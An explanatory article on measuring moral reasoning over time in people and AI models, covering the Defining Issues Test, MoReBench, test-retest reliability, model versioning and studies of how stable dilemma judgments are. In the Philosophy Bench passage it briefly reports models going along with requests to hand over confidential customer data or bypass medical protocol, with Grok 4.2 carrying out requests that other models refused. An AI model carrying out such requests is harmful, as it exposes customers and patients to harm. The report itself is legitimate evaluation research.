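# Measuring moral reasoning over time in people and AI models

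## What moral reasoning tests measure, and why they are usually given once

Moral reasoning is how someone works out what they ought to do and why. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than half a century, mostly by describing a hard case and asking what the person would do and why. Since about 2020, computer scientists have given similar cases to large language models, AI systems that answer written questions in writing. Both groups usually give the questions once and report a score based on that one set of answers. Whether testing once is enough depends on what the score is meant to measure.

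### Verdicts, reasons and dispositions

In the best-known test case, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife, and respondents say whether he should steal it from its inventor. Their yes or no is a moral verdict. A reason is what they offer in support of it, such as that a life outweighs a property right or that Heinz would go to prison. Testers assume that both reflect a disposition, a lasting tendency to judge cases of this kind in a certain way. They do not observe the disposition directly but infer it from a sample of verdicts and reasons.

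People can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Two people may agree that Heinz should steal the drug, one because his wife has a right to live and the other because his in-laws would never forgive him. People can also hold a verdict without being able to give a reason for it. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023), a review of measures of life-and-death moral decisions, describes research on "moral dumbfounding", in which people condemned offensive but harmless acts and could not explain why. Ni, Burns and colleagues also take individual differences in moral decision-making to imply distinct and stable patterns in how people think, feel and act, but showing that a pattern is stable requires measuring it more than once.

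### Instruments for people

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used an interview. The interviewer presents Heinz's dilemma and others like it, and asks what Heinz should do and why. A scorer then assigns the explanations to one of six stages. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) summarises these stages. At stages 1 and 2, the pre-conventional level, people reason from punishment, self-interest and the exchange of favours. At stages 3 and 4, the conventional level, they reason from approval, law and social order. At stages 5 and 6, the post-conventional level, they reason from rights and principles that may conflict with the law. "Heinz would go to jail" is a low-stage answer because it appeals to punishment, even though it supports obeying the law. Critics have objected that the scheme favours individualistic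 cultures, has a gender bias and neglects intuition and emotion.

Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, raised a different objection, to the interview itself. They argued that people can report the products of their thinking but not the operations behind them, much as a three-year-old speaks grammatically without being able to state a rule of grammar. They pointed out that Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while Carol Gilligan's talked like gender feminists. People asked to explain their thinking may be repeating the psychological theories of their time.

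James Rest's alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), appeared in 1974. He and his co-authors later admitted that it began as a "quick and dirty" way of finding Kohlberg's stages. The respondent reads a dilemma, picks one of two actions or "can't decide", rates twelve statements for their importance to the decision, and ranks the top four. Most statements correspond to one of Kohlberg's stages, but some are nonsense included to catch careless respondents. The main score, the P-score, depends only on the ranking. A post-conventional statement earns four points in first place, three in second, two in third and one in fourth, and the scorer multiplies the total by ten. Tanmay and colleagues give the example of a respondent who ranks statements 12, 7, 3 and 9 in that order. Only 12 and 3 are post-conventional, so the P-score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60 out of a possible 100.

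A person's decision about what Heinz should do does not affect their score on the DIT. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), which applies the test to AI models, calls this decision the moral judgment and treats the chosen statements as the reasoning. Inferring a disposition from those statements takes a further step. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which distributes the DIT, says in *Measures of Ethical Development* that the statements a person prefers are "presumably" a sign of the basic patterns of thought that guide that person's decisions outside the test.

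Researchers who use sacrificial dilemmas score the verdict instead. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, and the respondent says whether to divert it. Researchers often score the share of such cases in which the respondent accepts the sacrifice, and read a high share as a tendency to judge acts by their consequences. Ni and colleagues found twenty studies that developed or validated measures of life-and-death moral choice, seventeen with dilemmas and three with self-report scales. They judged two instruments psychometrically sound, the DIT and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, but thought both too narrow to serve as a gold standard. They also found no agreed definition of moral decision-making and little research on how the measures relate to each other.

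The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham's theory that people make moral judgments from a handful of innate intuitions, or foundations, about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Instead of considering dilemmas, respondents rate how relevant factors such as whether someone suffered emotionally are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The scorer averages the ratings for each foundation separately. Unlike a P-score, the resulting profile does not rank respondents from worse to better.

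### Benchmarks for AI models

Most AI researchers use a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers once and receives a score for. ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, set the early pattern. In a typical item, the model reads a short first-person account of something the narrator did and classifies the act as clearly wrong or not. The score is the percentage of answers that match human annotators' labels, so it measures the model's verdicts, mostly on cases where people agree.

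To score moral reasoning in *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 dilemmas, and 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about each case should contain or avoid. One dilemma concerns an AI chess tutor. Students rely on it so much that their own thinking suffers, but reducing its help could hurt them in an upcoming tournament. In a plain-language account of the benchmark, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) compare two models' responses to this dilemma. GPT-5-mini's response identified the trade-off and based its proposal on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response mentioned the damage to learning but did not weigh it against anything.

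Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers, marks whether the response meets it. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive ones. Suppose a rubric's criteria are weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3. A response that meets the +3 and the +1, misses the +2 and avoids the fault weighted −3 gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 available points, for a score of about 78.

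Chiu and colleagues scored the visible reasoning of fourteen models and found that it satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those on weighing considerations against each other. The rubrics do not seem to favor one verdict over another. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in thirty cases, and the two sets received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55.

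Philosophy Bench, by Benedict Brady, measures whether a model leans towards duty or outcomes, not how well it reasons. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, it consists of 100 scenarios, such as a sales executive who demands confidential customer data before a deadline, or a doctor who wants to bypass protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three AI models vote on which way each response leans. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of the requests that would break a duty-based principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Two of the judges, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

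These newer benchmarks respond to gaps documented in *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), which surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025. Sixty-six (96%) used static cases. All but one evaluated verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared them with some reference answer, although reasonable people disagree on many moral questions and a correct answer may not exist. Thirty-three papers (48%) asked for reasons, but none tested whether a model's verdict actually rested on the reasons it gave. In nearly every case, the morally relevant facts were already picked out, which *Beyond Verdicts* likens to doing 99% of the work for the model. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

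MoReBench partly addresses this because it scores reasons and has no reference verdict, but its cases are still fixed and tidy. Of the surveyed papers, 28 (41%) checked consistency across similar cases or repeated queries, which was the closest any came to repeated measurement. These checks are useful, but they don't follow a test-taker over months.

Julia Haas and colleagues made a related criticism in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the central distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, a competent judge of lies would make an exception for a lie that keeps a party a surprise, but not for one told on a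 particular day of the week. To find out whether a model does the same, testers have to present the case several times, changing both relevant and irrelevant details. They also need to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions when one version was multiple-choice and the other asked for a brief open reply. And they need new questions, since a model may have memorised the published ones and the commentary on them. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

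### Reliability and validity

How strong a conclusion any of these scores can support depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is how far it reflects what its users take it to measure.

The direct way to check reliability is to test the same people twice, over an interval in which nobody expects them to change, and to correlate the two sets of scores. The result is the test-retest correlation. Here are invented scores for five people who take a test twice, a month apart:

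| Person | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 60 |

Both columns average 40. Multiplying each person's two distances from 40 and adding the products gives 200 + 200 + 0 + 0 + 400 = 800. The squared distances add up to 1,000 in each column, so the correlation is 800 ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.80.

That correlation is about what Rest and colleagues report for the original DIT, whose test-retest correlation is in the upper .70s to low .80s, and most psychologists would call it respectable. Yet four of the five people's scores moved ten points although nothing had happened to them, and C and D changed places. (If the scores were closer together, the same correlation would go with smaller movements.) The correlation also can't detect an equal change in everyone's score. If all five people had gained exactly ten points,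 it would have been 1.0, because it depends on how people stand relative to each other and not on the level of the group.

Many studies report Cronbach's alpha instead, which measures how closely a test's items agree with one another. Researchers can compute alpha from a single sitting, but it doesn't show whether a test-taker would score similarly a month later.

A test can be reliable without measuring moral reasoning. Counting the words in each answer, for example, would give consistent results. Length also affects rubric scores, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On MoReBench's plain score, a small or mid-sized model scored highest in each of five model families. After Chiu and colleagues corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five.

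Wording can matter even more. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the public half of MoReBench, whose instructions call for criteria that most good responses would meet. They had one AI model flag and rewrite criteria that were too specific, and a second model review the rewrites. This process changed 5,043 of 11,450 criteria, or 44%. With the revised criteria, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

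Looser criteria are easier to meet, so scores were bound to rise somewhat, and the higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. But the scores rose 18 points with no change in the models, so "71 out of 100" at least partly reflects the rubric. The models' ranking changed less than their scores. The top three and the bottom three kept their places, although GPT-5.4 climbed from ninth to fifth. Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics, as the experts had, and three frontier models covered 84–89% of the human rubrics' content. They conclude that recent sceptics have underrated models' moral reasoning. At the least, a modest score on open-ended answers is weak evidence that a model does not know which considerations matter.

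Researchers can't express validity as a single number. Rest and colleagues cited seven kinds of evidence for the DIT's validity, including higher scores among people with more education, gains after ethics teaching, and links with opinions on public controversies. One of the nine properties on the checklist that Ni and colleagues applied is responsiveness, which is whether an instrument detects important changes over time. The reviewers treated it as not applicable to studies that were not longitudinal. Researchers can therefore validate a test thoroughly in the ordinary way without learning whether it tracks change well.

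### Why most testing is one-off

People usually take moral reasoning tests only once, in large part because testing requires money and labour. Kohlberg's method required extensive interviews. The DIT is easier to administer because it needs only paper and pencil, according to *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2*, but it still costs money. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists a scoring service for the original version or, for researchers with little money, a $50 manual for working out the P-score themselves. A second wave, meaning another round of measurement with the same test-takers, costs about as much as the first, and researchers have to find everyone again.

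Some participants will not come back for later waves of a study. If a study starts with 200 people and loses a fifth of those remaining before each new wave, about 102 are left at the fourth. If people with low scores are more likely to leave, the average score also rises even though nobody has changed.

An AI model does not drop out in this way, and testing it again is cheap. In the trial that Chiu and colleagues ran to choose a judge model, GPT-5-high agreed best with human graders and cost $156.12. They chose GPT-oss-120b, which did almost as well for $1.91. The main expense is writing good questions and rubrics, so researchers tend to use one set for as long as it lasts. Leaderboard organisers also keep the test fixed, because a ranking is meaningful only if every model has answered the same questions. They add each new model's score and have little reason to retest older models. Eventually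 the questions leak into training data (contamination) or most models score near the top (saturation), and researchers move on to another benchmark. Chiu and colleagues kept half of their scenarios private to delay contamination.

Psychologists, too, have wanted to keep their tests fixed. Rest and colleagues left the original DIT unchanged for more than 25 years so that studies would stay comparable. By the end of that period, one of its dilemmas still described the Vietnam War as a current event.

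The AI industry's release schedule is another reason models are usually tested only once. Developers publish test results when they release a model and then turn to the next one, and academics mostly test whatever is current. In 2023 Tanmay and colleagues gave the DIT to seven models, including text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI withdrew that version in January 2024, a few months after the paper appeared, so outside researchers can no longer retest it. Models with public weights can be retested years later because anyone can keep a copy.

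For many purposes, testing once is the right design. A hospital choosing between three AI models this month needs to know how they compare this month. In a single sitting, everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions, no one has practiced on an earlier round, and no one has dropped out. A single score is more informative when it can be compared with many others. In *Moral reasoning development*, Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues compiled norms for the revised DIT from 73,740 people tested between 2011 and 2020, so a teacher can compare a student's score with those of others at the same level of education.

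One-off tests are also easy to replicate and dispute. Zhu and Lazar could challenge MoReBench within months because they could reuse its public dilemmas and criteria. Replicating a study that followed the same people for ten years would take another ten years.

### What one score cannot support

A reader can't tell from a DIT score of 60 whether the same person would have scored 50 last week, or conclude from a ten-point gap between two people that one is the better reasoner. In the table above, D scored ten points higher than C on the first occasion and ten points lower on the second. Before treating such a gap as real, a reader needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has happened to change a person's reasoning, which requires testing the same person more than once.

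Testing people once also cannot show why age groups differ. If forty-year-olds outscore twenty-year-olds, people may improve with age, the older group may have had different schooling, or the two generations may have grown up with different ideas. Similarly, if an AI model scores 70 in a paper from March and 75 in another from October, the developer may have updated the model, its answers may vary between runs, or the second team may have used a different judge or reworded the rubric. In MoReBench, rewording the rubric changed the score by 18 points.

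One score is also a poor guide to how a model will behave under other instructions. In one condition, Philosophy Bench used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to direct models towards duty or towards outcomes. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted its leaning more than any other model. A score for Gemini without such instructions is accurate for that condition but may mislead a company that writes its own system prompt.

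The hardest inference is from performance to competence. A model that gives the right verdict on the surprise party may have weighed the friend's interests, or it may have seen the example in training. One answer can't distinguish these explanations, so a tester has to ask again without the party, then with the day of the week changed, and see which change alters the verdict.

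## Choosing what kind of change to measure, and how often

When a tester repeats a moral question and gets a different answer, the difference can have several unrelated causes. A study that detects one of them well is often useless for detecting the others, so researchers first need to decide which kind of change they want to measure.

### Kinds of change

Chance variation is the difference between answers when nothing relevant has changed. Someone who is undecided about Heinz may say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two runs can end in opposite verdicts. (A run is one answer to one question, with no memory of earlier runs.)

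A passing state shifts answers for a while and then wears off. Mood, fatigue, the company a person is in and the time of year can all have this effect. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is the conversation so far, which influences the next answer but normally has no effect on a new conversation.

Changes from learning and development last longer. For example, a student may reason differently after an ethics course, or a teenager may grow up and start to reason from principles instead of a desire for approval. A released model does not learn in this way because its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed between conversations. But a product built on the model may save notes about a user and use them in later sessions.

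Finally, different people or models may be taking the test each time. A school that tests its final-year class every June tests new students each year, so a rise in the average does not mean that any student improved. A new version of an AI model is also a different test-taker, even if it keeps the old name.

Scores can also move because the test has changed, as they did when Zhu and Lazar had the MoReBench rubrics reworded.

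### What counts as the same test-taker

A person who is tested twice is the same person both times, and the researcher can't stop them from remembering the first test. With an AI model, the tester has to decide what counts as the same test subject. The Substack essay *Version Drift* argues that the test subject is the whole configuration, including the exact model release, its instructions, its settings and its tools. For a moral reasoning test, the tester should hold constant or record the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the memory.

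The weights are the easiest part to hold constant, at least for developers who use a model directly through its programming interface (API). According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed version, and any update gets a new ID. Some older Claude models also have a shorter alias that points to the latest dated release, so a tester who uses the alias may later get a different model. Anthropic also warns that the software around a model, such as its safety classifiers, can change and occasionally alter the model's behaviour slightly.

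Consumer products are harder to keep constant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT to make its personality more conversational. On 10 January it had reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings, and by mistake on a third. It restored the third on 4 February. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 Thinking in December and again in late January could have compared two different amounts of reasoning under the same model name.

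In ChatGPT, the model that answers can depend on the question. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. So a dilemma told as a desperate user's own story might have gone to a different model than the same dilemma told about Heinz. Since March 2026, ChatGPT has switched paying users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, so a long test could begin with one model and end with another.

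Tools matter because a model that can search the web may find published commentary on the dilemma, and the search results will differ from month to month. A tester who wants to measure chance variation should switch memory off and start a new conversation for every run. To find out whether an assistant's judgments have shifted over months with one user, the tester has to leave memory on and should save a copy of its contents at each session.

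The model being tested can also change during a long conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A researcher following one of them would have been comparing answers from different models.

If only one part of the configuration changes between two tests, and the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the tester can reasonably attribute the difference to that part. If several parts change, or the developer does not disclose what it changed, the tester can report that the answers changed but not why.

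### Designs and intervals

The table lists common designs and the kinds of change each suits. In a panel, researchers test the same people repeatedly, while in repeated cross-sections they draw a new sample each time. The intervals are rough guides.

| Design | Interval | Best suited to | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one question | Minutes | Chance variation in a model | Later changes to the model |
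| Tracking within a conversation | Every few turns | Effects of what the user has said | Whether they outlast the conversation |
| Panel over weeks | 2–8 weeks | Chance variation in people, effects of a short course | Slow development |
| Panel over years | 1 year or more | Development | Ups and downs between waves |
| Repeated cross-sections | Weekly to yearly | Shifts in a population, seasons | Which individuals changed |
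| Experience sampling | Several times a day | Passing states, the order of events | Lasting change |
| Re-testing after an event | Just before and after | A new model version or system prompt | Changes nobody announced |

Most studies need to measure more than one kind of change. A researcher who wants to show that a panel has developed over four years also needs a measurement of how much scores vary over four weeks. A tester who wants to attribute a changed verdict to a model update needs repeated runs on the old version, collected before the developer withdraws it.

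*Version Drift* recommends re-testing a model whenever something changes, such as the system prompt, a tool or the scoring method, and also running scheduled checks. The thinking-time mistake is a good argument for scheduled checks, because OpenAI could not have announced a change it did not know it had made. For systems in daily use, frequent scheduled checks come close to continuous monitoring.

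With only two waves of measurement, researchers can tell how much a score changed but not when. A score that rises from 40 to 46 over two years may have climbed steadily, or jumped in the first month and stayed there, and only measurements in between can show which happened.

### Medical students tested three ways

A study of medical students in Zagreb shows how much findings can depend on study design. In *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, Hren, Marušić and Marušić (2011) examined whether moral reasoning changes when students move from lectures to clinical work, which becomes the main part of the curriculum in the fourth year. They used the revised Defining Issues Test (DIT), which separately scores reasoning from personal interest, from norms and from post-conventional principles.

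In autumn 2002, researchers tested 207 second-year students, and a year later they tested the next second-year class, of 192. In autumn 2004 they tested 707 students from all six years. Using codes the students had chosen for themselves, they could match 75 of the 2002 group, by then in their fourth year, and 61 of the 2003 group, by then in their third, to their earlier tests, which was only about a third of each class.

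The 2004 survey tested different students in each year of study. Third-year students had the highest post-conventional scores, and scores declined from the third year to the sixth. Taken alone, the survey suggests that scores rise and then fall as students progress, but the third-years of 2004 may have been an unusual class.

The matched students did not show the same pattern. Their average post-conventional score rose from 34.7 to 34.8 among those retested in their fourth year and from 35.2 to 37.6 among those retested in their third, but neither change was statistically significant. Within each average, students who had first relied mainly on personal interest or norms gained post-conventional points, while those who had started out mainly post-conventional lost points and moved towards norms.

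Hren and colleagues concluded that clinical teaching had caused moral reasoning to regress, and suggested that students adapt to a rigid hospital hierarchy. Their data probably do not support this conclusion, because regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. People with very high scores have usually had some luck, and on average they score lower next time. Suppose the average is 35 and the test-retest correlation is 0.8. A student who first scored 55 would then score, on average, 35 + 0.8 × 20 = 51 on the retest, and one who first scored 15 would score 19, even if neither student's reasoning had changed.

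The researchers could not exclude this explanation but thought it minor. They argued that if luck were responsible, students who started with low personal-interest scores should have risen on that scale, but they did not. However, average personal-interest scores fell by 2.0 points in one group and 3.6 in the other. Neither fall was statistically significant, but a general decline of that size could have cancelled out the expected rise.

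The clinical explanation also fits the timing poorly. Students retested after one year showed the same pattern as those retested after two, even though the one-year group had only just entered the year in which students take their first clinical course.

In 2004 the matched third-years scored higher than the matched fourth-years, as in the full survey. This agreement between the two designs is weak confirmation, because the matched students were part of that survey. Nobody was retested after the fourth year, so the evidence for a decline after that point comes entirely from comparing different students.

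To check for differences between intakes, known as cohort effects, Hren and colleagues compared the three second-year classes. The classes' average post-conventional scores were 35.2, 33.7 and 32.3, which did not differ significantly. But the 2.9-point gap between the first and last classes is larger than the third-years' 2.4-point rise, so it seems premature to rule out cohort effects.

### Moral events, several times a day

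A yearly test can't track changes that come and go within a day. For these, researchers use experience sampling, in which they prompt people repeatedly during daily life to report what is happening. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) sent 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five prompts a day for three days. Each prompt asked whether, in the past hour, they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Participants returned 13,240 reports, an average of about 10.6 each, and 28.9% of the reports described such an act.

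A single survey asking people how often they do good or bad things would not have recorded the order of events. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who had been treated well were more likely than average to do something good later the same day. Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality* puts the increase at about 11%. People who had done something good themselves were about 5% less likely to do good again that day and about 4% more likely to do something bad, a pattern called moral licensing.

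A one-off survey could even have suggested the opposite of licensing. If generous people do more good and less harm than others overall, good and bad acts will be negatively related across people, even though doing a good act may make a person slightly more likely to do a bad one later that day.

Later work suggests that licensing depends on whether anyone is watching. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) when other people observed the participants, and close to zero when nobody did. Anyone sampling moral behaviour through the day should therefore record who was present.

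Who people are with also seems to affect what they value. In *Binding moral values gain importance in the presence of close others*, Yudkin, Gantman and colleagues (2021) prompted 1,166 people by smartphone and found that they rated loyalty, authority and purity as more important when they were with someone close to them. The data covered only 1,951 moments, fewer than two per person, so much of the comparison was between different people rather than the same person in different company. To address this, the researchers ran experiments that randomly assigned people to imagine being with someone close or distant, and found a similar result.

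Frequent prompting can make people look for moral events they would otherwise have ignored. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to the figure of 28.9% in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. They analysed 50,961 short recordings of everyday talk from 542 people and found moral content in only 4.7%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an hour counts as moral if anything morally relevant happened in it, whereas a recording counts only if someone was talking about a moral matter at that moment. The objection still applies to any study that asks people about morality five times a day.

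### Moral values by season

Some temporary states last for months, so three days of prompts would miss them. Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analysed 232,975 responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that Americans submitted to a website between 2011 and 2020. In weekly averages, support for loyalty, authority and purity was highest around March and September and lowest around June and December, while support for care and fairness showed no consistent cycle. After finding the pattern in the data for 2017 and 2018, they registered a plan to look for it in the other eight years, and found it in seven.

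How large the seasonal cycle looks depends on the unit of analysis. It accounts for about 14% of the variation between weekly averages but less than 1% of the variation between individuals, where its standardised coefficient is 0.08 (0.08² = 0.0064). An average week includes about 450 people, so most of their personal differences cancel out in the weekly average while the effect of the season remains.

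If Hohm and colleagues had run only one survey, they would have found one level of support and had no reason to suspect that it depended on the month. Two surveys could have been more misleading, because a team that polled in June of one year and September of the next might have mistaken a seasonal difference for a lasting change and reported that Americans were becoming more loyal and traditional.

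Their design still cannot show that any one person changes with the seasons, because different people answered each week. In another year of data, with 24,199 respondents, women were overrepresented in spring, and older and wealthier people were overrepresented in summer and winter. That year's seasonal cycle was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income, religiosity and politics. Such an adjustment covers only the characteristics the researchers measured. Hohm and colleagues say that following the same people through the year would be a more rigorous test.

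*Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026) partly supports this. It analysed a different questionnaire that 31,981 Americans had completed on the same website, and found that conformity peaked in February and March and again, less strongly, in August and September. The study could not adjust for differences in who chose to respond at different times, so it is not independent evidence against self-selection.

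Bazaz and colleagues warn that seasonal cycles can mislead researchers who test people before and after an intervention. For example, a course on civic duty might run from June to September. A coefficient of 0.08 implies a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation between the cycle's trough and peak. If the cycle reflects real change in individuals, support for authority would rise by about that much even if the course did nothing. Testing a comparison group on the same two dates solves the problem, since the season should affect both groups equally.

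A regular testing schedule can hide a change like this cycle. A researcher who tested a panel every March and September would measure only the two peaks and conclude that values are stable all year. Testing every month would give about six measurements per cycle, but the same people would have to answer the same questionnaire twelve times a year.

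## Telling a change of mind from noise in people

If someone answers a moral question one way in March and another way in May, they may have changed their mind, or the difference may be chance variation. To judge which is more likely, a researcher measures how much people's answers vary over an interval too short for much real change, then checks whether the difference between March and May is larger.

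### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Psychologists had rarely taken that first step with moral dilemmas. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), they knew of only one earlier study that addressed the question directly. They recruited 461 adults online, most of them British, and gave them six sacrificial dilemmas. In each, an agent could save five people by causing one person's death. Participants rated the act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither".

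Participants judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, in the same order. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the cases harder to recognise. Careless answers would look like instability, so each wave included an attention check written to resemble a dilemma. After dropout and failed checks, 288 people remained.

| Dilemma: should the agent… | Correlation | Rating changed | Crossed the midpoint |
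|---|---|---|---|
| lure a shark towards one swimmer? | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| divert poison gas towards one worker? | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| push a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car? | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| kill one patient for their organs? | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| kill a fellow hostage to free the rest? | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers? | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

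About half of the ratings changed within a week, by an average of 1.9 points. In 14% of cases the participant crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these reversals averaged 3.6 points. In about another 11%, the participant moved onto or off the midpoint.

The organ case shows why a study should report more than a correlation. It had the fewest changes of any dilemma, yet its correlation was below average, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient. When people's ratings differ so little, a few large reversals are enough to lower the correlation.

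The reversals were spread across many participants rather than coming from a few careless ones. Just over half (54%) reversed at least one judgment, and most of those reversed only one or two. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, about 41% of participants would have had no reversals. The actual figure was 46%, so reversals were only slightly more concentrated than in that case.

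Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. If people had become surer of their views, their ratings should have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint were in that direction.

Some studies use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, or as deontologists, who judge them by moral rules. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one participant in seven would fall into a different class a week later, and they consider that much error unacceptable.

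### Did people change their minds for reasons?

Some of these changes could have come from reflection, since a week is long enough to think a dilemma over or discuss it with a friend. To find out, the researchers invited the same people back for a third wave after another six to eight days, and 241 gave usable answers. Their judgments were somewhat steadier, with an average correlation of 0.74, but 43% of ratings still changed and 12% crossed the midpoint.

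Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change made for good reasons should usually last. But people who changed their rating of a dilemma between the first two waves were more likely to change it again. Their odds of doing so were about three times those of people who had not changed, and about five times for reversals. This shows that people waver repeatedly over the same dilemma, but not how much of the first change they took back.

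*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same data, offers a better way to tell lasting changes from noise. Suppose someone's underlying view of a dilemma stays fixed at 4, but chance pushes their first rating down to 3 and their second up to 5. Their third rating will on average be 4, so a rise of two points is followed by a fall of one. If chance were the only source of change, each shift would be followed, on average, by one half as large in the opposite direction, and the slope relating the second shift to the first would be −0.5. If every change lasted, the slope would be 0.

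Rehren found a slope of −0.39. On the simplest reading, 78% of the variance in the shifts was noise (0.39 ÷ 0.5), and the other 22% came from changes that lasted at least a week. That split is rough, because the slope would also move away from −0.5 if the amount of noise changed from one wave to the next. Still, most of the movement looks like noise, though probably not all of it.

The researchers also asked whether reflective people changed their ratings more often. They measured open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking, and the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer in short puzzles. None of these predicted whether a rating would change, but two weakly predicted reversals. People who enjoyed thinking reversed slightly more often, and people who did well on the puzzles reversed slightly less often. The scale for enjoyment of thinking had poor internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of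 0.47), so that result deserves little weight.

Finally, they asked participants directly about changes of mind. Nearly half (46.5%) had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind as a result. This group accounted for 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two waves and 18.8% of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong stress that these shares are small. It seems more important that they are barely larger than the group's 16.2% share of the sample, which means that people who reported a change of mind changed their ratings about as often as everyone else.

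Reasons may still affect moral judgment. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who think about their reasons before answering give more weight to moral norms. But participants in the week-apart study were not asked to reconsider anything, and their self-reports may have been inaccurate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a stronger test, in which researchers give people arguments against some of their judgments between waves. Researchers could then compare changes on those dilemmas with changes on the rest.

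### Single answers and averages

The one earlier study also reported a correlation of 0.66, but the two figures measure different things. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) tested 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, and the researchers correlated each person's average answer in one session with their average in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a separate correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the six correlations.

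Averaging a person's answers cancels out some of the noise, so averages normally correlate more strongly than single answers do. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain when all the questions measure one tendency and their errors are independent. If single ratings correlate at 0.66, averages of five should correlate at

5 × 0.66 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.66) = 0.91.

If the dilemmas had nothing in common, averaging would leave the correlation at 0.66. Dilemmas of this kind probably fall between these extremes. A correlation of 0.66 between averages of five answers therefore implies that single answers correlated at between 0.28 and 0.66. The people in the 2017 study were thus probably less consistent on individual dilemmas than those in the later one, although the yes-or-no format may be partly responsible because it forces undecided people to pick a side.

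Helzer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people's moral judgments are robustly consistent. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, each participant made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect the answers, and the aggregated judgments were almost perfectly consistent. This is compatible with frequent changes on single dilemmas, because a person can change their answers to the gas and shark dilemmas and still accept more sacrifices than most people every time.

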